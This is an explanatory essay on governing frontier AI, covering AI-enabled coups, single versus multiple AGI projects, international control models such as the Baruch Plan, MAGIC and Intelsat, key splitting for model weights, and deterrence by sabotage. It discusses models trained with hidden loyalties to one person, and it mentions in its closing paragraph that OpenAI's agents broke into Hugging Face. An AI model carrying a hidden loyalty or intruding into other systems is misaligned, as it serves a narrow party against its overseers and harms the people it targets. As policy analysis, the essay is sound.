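The main concern in "AI-Enabled Coups" is AI that is loyal to one person. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. A developer could also train a hidden loyalty into a model that the military later buys. Another concern is that a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design. No known coup has relied on AI in this way, so the paper's argument is a forecast about systems more capable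 than today's.

Either a company or a government could produce an AI-enabled coup. A company executive has the model but no army, and would have to deceive or subvert the people who have one, while a president has an army whose members can refuse orders. State ownership of the weights would put both the soldiers and the AI systems that might replace them under one chain of command.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree that AI must never help anyone seize power, and independent experts to check models for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to share powerful capabilities. Militaries, they argue, should buy AI from more than one supplier, which would be impossible under a state monopoly.

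### One project against several

In an earlier research note for Forethought, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson ask whether the United States and its allies should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. They conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stress that they are very unsure.

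A single project would have no Western competitor to race against, though teams within it could still race each other. Regulation could also slow separate companies down without a merger. Merging the companies would also end their competition to look responsible and to find faults in each other's systems. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips could give the project a longer lead and so more time to be careful, but bureaucracy could slow it down, and China might respond by merging its own laboratories or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

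Security is another uncertain benefit. A single project has fewer systems to protect and more money for each, but it is also a more attractive target, and rival states would aim all their efforts at it. If three companies each have an independent 3% yearly risk of theft, the chance that at least one model is stolen each year is 8.7%. Merging them improves security only if the merged project's yearly risk is below 8.7%. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. Officials could also bring separate companies up to the same security standard.

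It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. Competing developers have the skill and motive to expose one another's misconduct, and they sell advanced AI to outsiders because a rival would if they didn't. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would also have closer ties to the government, because the president can work far more closely with one project than with ten.

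Having several holders can be riskier than having one, because each of them might misuse its model. Suppose that every holder has the same small chance of attempting a coup, and that an attempt succeeds unless another holder exposes it. Four holders means four times as many possible plotters, so the total risk is lower than with one holder only if each of the others has more than a 37% chance of exposing a plot. At 50%, four holders carry half the risk of one, but at 30% they carry about 1.4 times as much. These figures leave out courts, journalists and employees, who could also expose a plot. The case for several holders therefore depends on how well outsiders can see what each one is doing, which makes audits and whistleblower protection as important as the number of holders.

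### A state monopoly and a private one

If only one body is going to hold the best weights, the choice is between a public monopoly and a private one.

| Risk | State monopoly | Private monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Officials already command police and soldiers, and could turn the model on critics | Executives could exploit customers or subvert officials, but the state can still arrest them |
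| Theft | Better vetting and intelligence, but a prime target for rival states | Weaker vetting and warnings, and the same thieves |
| Error | Secrecy can hide mistakes, and the government judges its own project | The company can hide mistakes too, but injured customers can sue and a separate regulator can step in |
| Racing | No domestic rival, but other states may speed up | No domestic rival, but investors still want quick returns |

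Forethought suggests that a state project let many companies adapt its model and sell access to it, so that the public benefits from competition. The project would have to disclose its capabilities and its analyses of risk. The law could also bar it from buying advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. Leicht would divide authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies.

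Ball proposes that the government test privately held models for national security risks and that a network of independent organisations check companies' claims about safety and security. A golden share could also let the government veto the most dangerous releases, and the regulation discussed earlier could provide for fines and emergency orders.

Forethought doubts that safeguards on a state project would last. A government can change its own rules, and nobody may be able to stop a project powerful enough to ignore them. A competing company, by contrast, has to sell its services to survive. A private monopoly could also outgrow its safeguards, but until then it faces a regulator with its own staff, budget and police, which can find fault with the company without admitting a failure of its own. Public ownership removes this separation, so courts and the legislature would have to provide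 the oversight, although they know less about AI and see less of what happens in secret.

A private holder can also get the state's help with security, so the case for public ownership is strongest where supervision has already failed: one company is far ahead, officials can't judge what it is doing, and it has begun to disregard their orders. A government in that position might have to take the company over, but it would then be putting the model under officials who could not understand it.

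## Joint possession by several states

If a government took over its country's leading AI company, its own voters and courts could at least try to restrain it. People in other countries would face the same risk from a pathogen or cyberattack designed with the model, but would have no vote and probably no court to turn to. The same is true when a private company holds the weights under its own country's rules. Some people therefore want several states to hold the most capable models jointly.

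Kant's theory supports part of this argument, since he thought states' rights stay provisional until states live under a common law. But he doubted that anyone could govern a union of all states, and settled for a congress that members may leave at any time. A joint holder of weights would probably look more like the congress. It could decide which of its members owns a model, but it could not impose duties on outsiders without their consent.

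### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government offered to hand the technology to an international owner. Consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had developed the idea that spring in the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They thought inspection alone could not keep countries from making bombs, so they wanted a United Nations agency to own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would have all of them if the agreement collapsed.

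Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a tougher version on 14 June. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. He argued that this monopoly would make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant outside its control would be an obvious violation. He said the authority also had to lead the world in atomic knowledge so that it could recognise misuse.

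Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, who could not be protected by a veto. The earlier report had relied on openness and cooperation instead, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, the veto would stay, and each country would punish its own offenders. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended the plan. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

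*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) argues that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. One obstacle was that Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States revealed anything comparable. Henry Wallace, then commerce secretary, compared the Soviet Union to a card player who had to show his only two cards before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have exposed Soviet military secrets.

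Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to overcome these problems. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years, and Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. He and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe a deal was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents.

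States that tried to pool model weights would face the same problem with the order of steps. If the United States shared its weights first, it could not take them back, and if China first revealed the locations of its data centres, it could not make them secret again. Zaidi and Dafoe say AI is also harder to control than nuclear weapons because companies develop it, outsiders have more difficulty verifying what a country is doing, and its military value has no obvious ceiling. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more bombs, whereas a country slightly behind in AI may fear falling further behind. They also draw the more hopeful lesson that fear of a technology can turn a proposal that once seemed naive into official policy within months.

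### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium for AI similar to Baruch's authority. It would be the only body in the world allowed to train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and it would be lowered as methods improved. Member states would order cloud companies to block larger training runs and would stop selling advanced chips to countries that refused to take part.

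The consortium would keep its weights on an isolated network at one of the most secure sites on earth, perhaps in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. It would start with models no more capable than existing ones and build stronger ones only after showing that the earlier ones were safe. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. But few of the many countries taking part in the ban would take part in the most sensitive research, and the consortium would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

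*Taking control* (2023) combines the same consortium with a worldwide limit on computing power, and presents the consortium as a way to give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. How democratic it would be depends on who votes. Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule, so it is impossible to tell whether the consortium would restrain its strongest members or help them restrain everyone else. They also leave aside whether governments would agree to the limit.

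Hausenloy and colleagues concede that central control could slow safety research. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories with separate scientific leadership, though several sites would be harder to guard than one.

### Votes in proportion to shares

A state with a large lead is unlikely to accept one vote per country. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the United States, despite its lead, shared control of satellite communications through Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 that ran a worldwide satellite network. Votes depended on expected use, and the United States started with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Important decisions required a further 12.5% of the votes, so the United States needed some European support.

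The network reached every continent by 1969. In 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American share at 40%. The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a purely American network would have helped less with that. The United States accepted less influence later in return for a quick agreement and control over early decisions.

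An important difference from Intelsat is that a country could copy a model's weights and keep them after leaving the project, whereas a country that left Intelsat could not take the satellites with it. The 2025 report leaves open how an AI project could enforce its members' promises.

MacAskill tentatively proposes a multinational AGI project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he calls work in progress. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI, and the project would own the resulting models. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that refrain from training frontier models. Other countries and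 companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

With 52% of the votes, the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights or deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The requirement for founders' consent may be the only real limit on American power. If companies bought all the shares on offer and only the founders voted, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, enough to reach two-thirds alone. It would still need the consent of five other founders, so the others could block a major decision, though they could never make one without the United States.

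The project would be better than a purely American one for the other founders, but the improvement would be smaller for everyone else, since the nine countries have less than a tenth of the world's population. MacAskill calls this unjust but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. His draft treaty requires a permanent agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's members could correct an unequal start by renegotiating, but by the time the members of an AGI project renegotiated, its early decisions might already have settled the balance of power.

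### Joint possession and joint inspection

States can also supervise AI together without holding any weights. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) see no prospect that public institutions in democratic countries will soon match the money and staff of private AI companies. They propose a small defence coalition, built around the American and British institutes that test AI models, to study how hostile states might use AI and to prepare countermeasures. The companies would keep their weights, and each country would regulate its own companies.

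The coalition might still hold some weights jointly. Zelikow and colleagues think it may have to train models designed to do terrible harm, to learn what an enemy could do and how to recognise the signs. Those few models could be more dangerous than anything the companies sell.

Zelikow and colleagues also describe a wider group of countries that supply AI chips and computing power. This group could offer other countries the benefits of safe AI in return for limits on what they do, and enforce the bargain by withholding chips. The United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the supply of hardware outside China. They consider the idea worth exploring but take no position on it, because governments have not yet worked out their relations with their own companies.

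| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who decides | Who may use the models | Who enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch's authority, applied to AI | The authority | The authority, with no veto over punishment | Licensed users, for safe purposes | The states that sign |
| MAGIC | The consortium | Not specified | The consortium, with vetted results going to members | Members, through cloud companies and chip controls |
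| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, each with an encrypted part | Countries with shares, the United States having the most | Members, and others on limited terms | Members, by excluding offenders from AI trade |
| Defence coalition and suppliers' group | Companies, and the coalition for its own test models | National governments | The companies' customers | National regulators and chip exporters |
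| Joint inspection | Companies or national governments | Each holder, within agreed limits | Whoever the holder admits | States, acting on inspectors' reports |

Inspectors can check many of the rules that states might agree on without having a copy of the weights. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls for caps on the computing power used to train or run a model, and wants them built partly into the chips. He thinks states could verify the caps through the few companies that make such chips. Inspectors would mostly count chips and measure their use.

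A state that holds the weights itself can expel inspectors and keep the model. A joint holder could in principle prevent this by storing the weights outside any one member's control. Baruch's argument for a monopoly also applies to large training runs, because every large run outside the joint project would be a violation. It applies less well to a stolen copy running in an ordinary data centre, because the copy looks like any other program from the outside.

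### Splitting the key

MacAskill wants to encrypt the weights so that no founding state can open them alone. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to share control like this, by splitting a secret among *n* parties so that any *k* of them can recover it. The parties can encrypt the weight file with a single key and split only the key, which is much easier than splitting terabytes of weights.

Suppose three states want any two of them to be able to recover a key, and the key is the number 7. They choose a random slope, say 3, and draw the line:

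f(x) = 7 + 3x

The first state gets f(1) = 10, the second f(2) = 13 and the third f(3) = 16. Any two states know two points and can draw the line. The first and third, for example, find a slope of (16 − 10) / 2 = 3, follow the line back to x = 0 and get the key, 7. One state alone knows only one point, and a line can connect that point to any possible key. Real systems use enormous numbers and do the arithmetic with remainders, so a single share reveals nothing about the key. To require six of nine parties, they replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine.

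The choice of *k* involves a trade-off. Suppose each of nine members has a 10% chance of losing its share to the same thief in a given year, and a 10% chance of refusing when the project has a good reason to unlock the weights. If these events are independent, the risks are as follows.

| Members needed to unlock | Chance that the thief gets enough shares | Chance that too few members agree |
|---|---|---|
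| 1 of 9 | 61% | Almost none |
| 3 of 9 | 5.3% | Almost none |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 9 of 9 | Almost none | 61% |

Six of nine is a weaker compromise than it looks because real states do not decide independently. If four founders always follow the same leader, they all refuse whenever he does, which raises the chance of deadlock to at least 10%. Similarly, if every member buys its vault from the same supplier, one flaw could expose many shares at once.

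If the key is split among the members, no single government, including the American one, could leave the project and open the stored file with only its own share. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, by contrast, each side would have been left with working nuclear plants if it had collapsed.

The protection is much weaker while the model runs. Ordinary chips need the weights in readable form, and half of the project's data centres would be on American soil. Soldiers who seized one of these data centres could copy the weights without anyone's share if they found them unprotected in memory. Copying a two-terabyte file over an internal connection of 100 gigabits a second would take less than three minutes. Chips that decrypt weights only inside themselves would make this harder, but current AI chips are poorly protected against someone who physically controls them. Training exposes the weights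 for longer, since it can take months.

For this reason, MacAskill would also give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut the data centres down. A switch has to work before the copying ends, because it has no effect on a copy that has already been taken. If any one founder can use it, the project also becomes easy to disrupt. If each of nine founders had an independent 2% chance a year of stopping the project without good reason, the chance of at least one such stoppage in a year would be about 17%.

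Splitting the key to the weights among member states cannot stop outsiders from running a rival project, or engineers from taking home what they know. Forethought therefore wants members to ban large training runs outside the joint project and to fund runs three to ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt. This would give the joint project enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments. It could also make those moments arrive sooner, which MacAskill accepts in exchange for more control.

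### Punishing a powerful member

Someone must act when a state breaks the agreement. Baruch thought removing the veto would help, but Wallace pointed out that states could respond to a violation, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. The hard part was getting states to use force against a great power, and a voting rule could not make them willing to do so.

The smaller founders of an AI project would have some economic leverage. The Netherlands makes machines that chip factories cannot currently replace, and other founders supply essential parts and materials. They could stop deliveries if the United States seized the project. This threat is strongest while the United States still needs more chips. It may have little effect once the United States has enough to run a decisive model.

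Threats against outsiders have similar limits. Countries that trained large models without permission would lose access to the project's models and to AI-related trade. That might persuade a country that could not build a frontier model anyway. China has its own developers and a large home market, so it could more easily do without the trade.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states may restrain each other without any agreement. If one state seemed close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through covert interference and cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing the data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

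This is private self-defence at the level of states. Aguirre likewise expects that major powers "will not sit idly by" while an adversary develops a technology that could give it a decisive advantage. That is plausible as a prediction, because states have sabotaged and bombed rivals' nuclear facilities to stop them from getting nuclear weapons.

Critics, among them researchers at RAND, doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim needs only to strike back afterwards. To stop a secret AI project, a rival has to notice it in time, judge correctly that it is close to a dangerous threshold, and intervene without starting a war. If, for example, rivals have a 70% chance of noticing such a project and their sabotage then has a 70% chance of working, the project still survives about half the time. A government that learns this may take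 the risk, hide its data centres or scatter them.

Sabotage also works better against a training run than against finished weights. Destroying a data centre delays a model still in training, but once the weights exist, their owner can keep copies in many places. Rivals therefore have a reason to attack early, when the evidence that a project is dangerous is weakest.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to make the threat of sabotage more stable by having states agree on what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. These measures would turn deterrence into a limited form of joint oversight. A state that expected sabotage might admit inspectors it would otherwise have refused, to show that its project was harmless. But inspections would also give its rivals more information about the sites they were threatening to attack, and the same objection helped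 to defeat the Baruch Plan.

### Where governments stand

In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey in Britain, point out that allied governments and businesses lost access without warning or contractual remedy in June 2026, when the American export order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. They conclude that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from allies.

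Woodward and Rogoyski do not think most countries can solve this by training their own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for such work, and the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A group of countries that could just afford one today would need four to 12 times as much money in two years. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend a mix of cheaper measures: negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers, keeping open-weight models in reserve and pooling resources within a region.

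An ally can get a guarantee of access more easily than a share of the weights, but the guarantee is less secure. If an American president withdrew a promised model during a crisis, the United States would face diplomatic protests and perhaps a claim for damages, but the ally would still be without the model.

Testing is the easiest kind of cooperation because it does not require governments to share ownership. In July, a month after the order, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber skills. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. An ally that kept K3 in reserve would therefore have a useful but clearly weaker model.

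Woodward and Rogoyski consider this reserve more exposed to politics than people assume. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and the Chinese government already controls exports of some AI technology. In 2020 it restricted exports of personalised recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say over a sale of TikTok. If it extended such controls to frontier weights, Chinese developers could no longer publish them freely. Countries that had turned to Chinese models because of the American order would then depend on a second government's permission. Copies already in circulation would keep working but fall behind the frontier.

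The United States and China, which have the most capable models, have so far agreed to talk. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November.

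An incident channel does not require either country to give up weights, reveal its data centres or accept inspectors, which probably made it easier to agree on. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, as OpenAI's did into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might think the intrusion was an attempt to steal the laboratory's weights or sabotage its next model. A quick explanation from Washington through the channel could keep them from retaliating.
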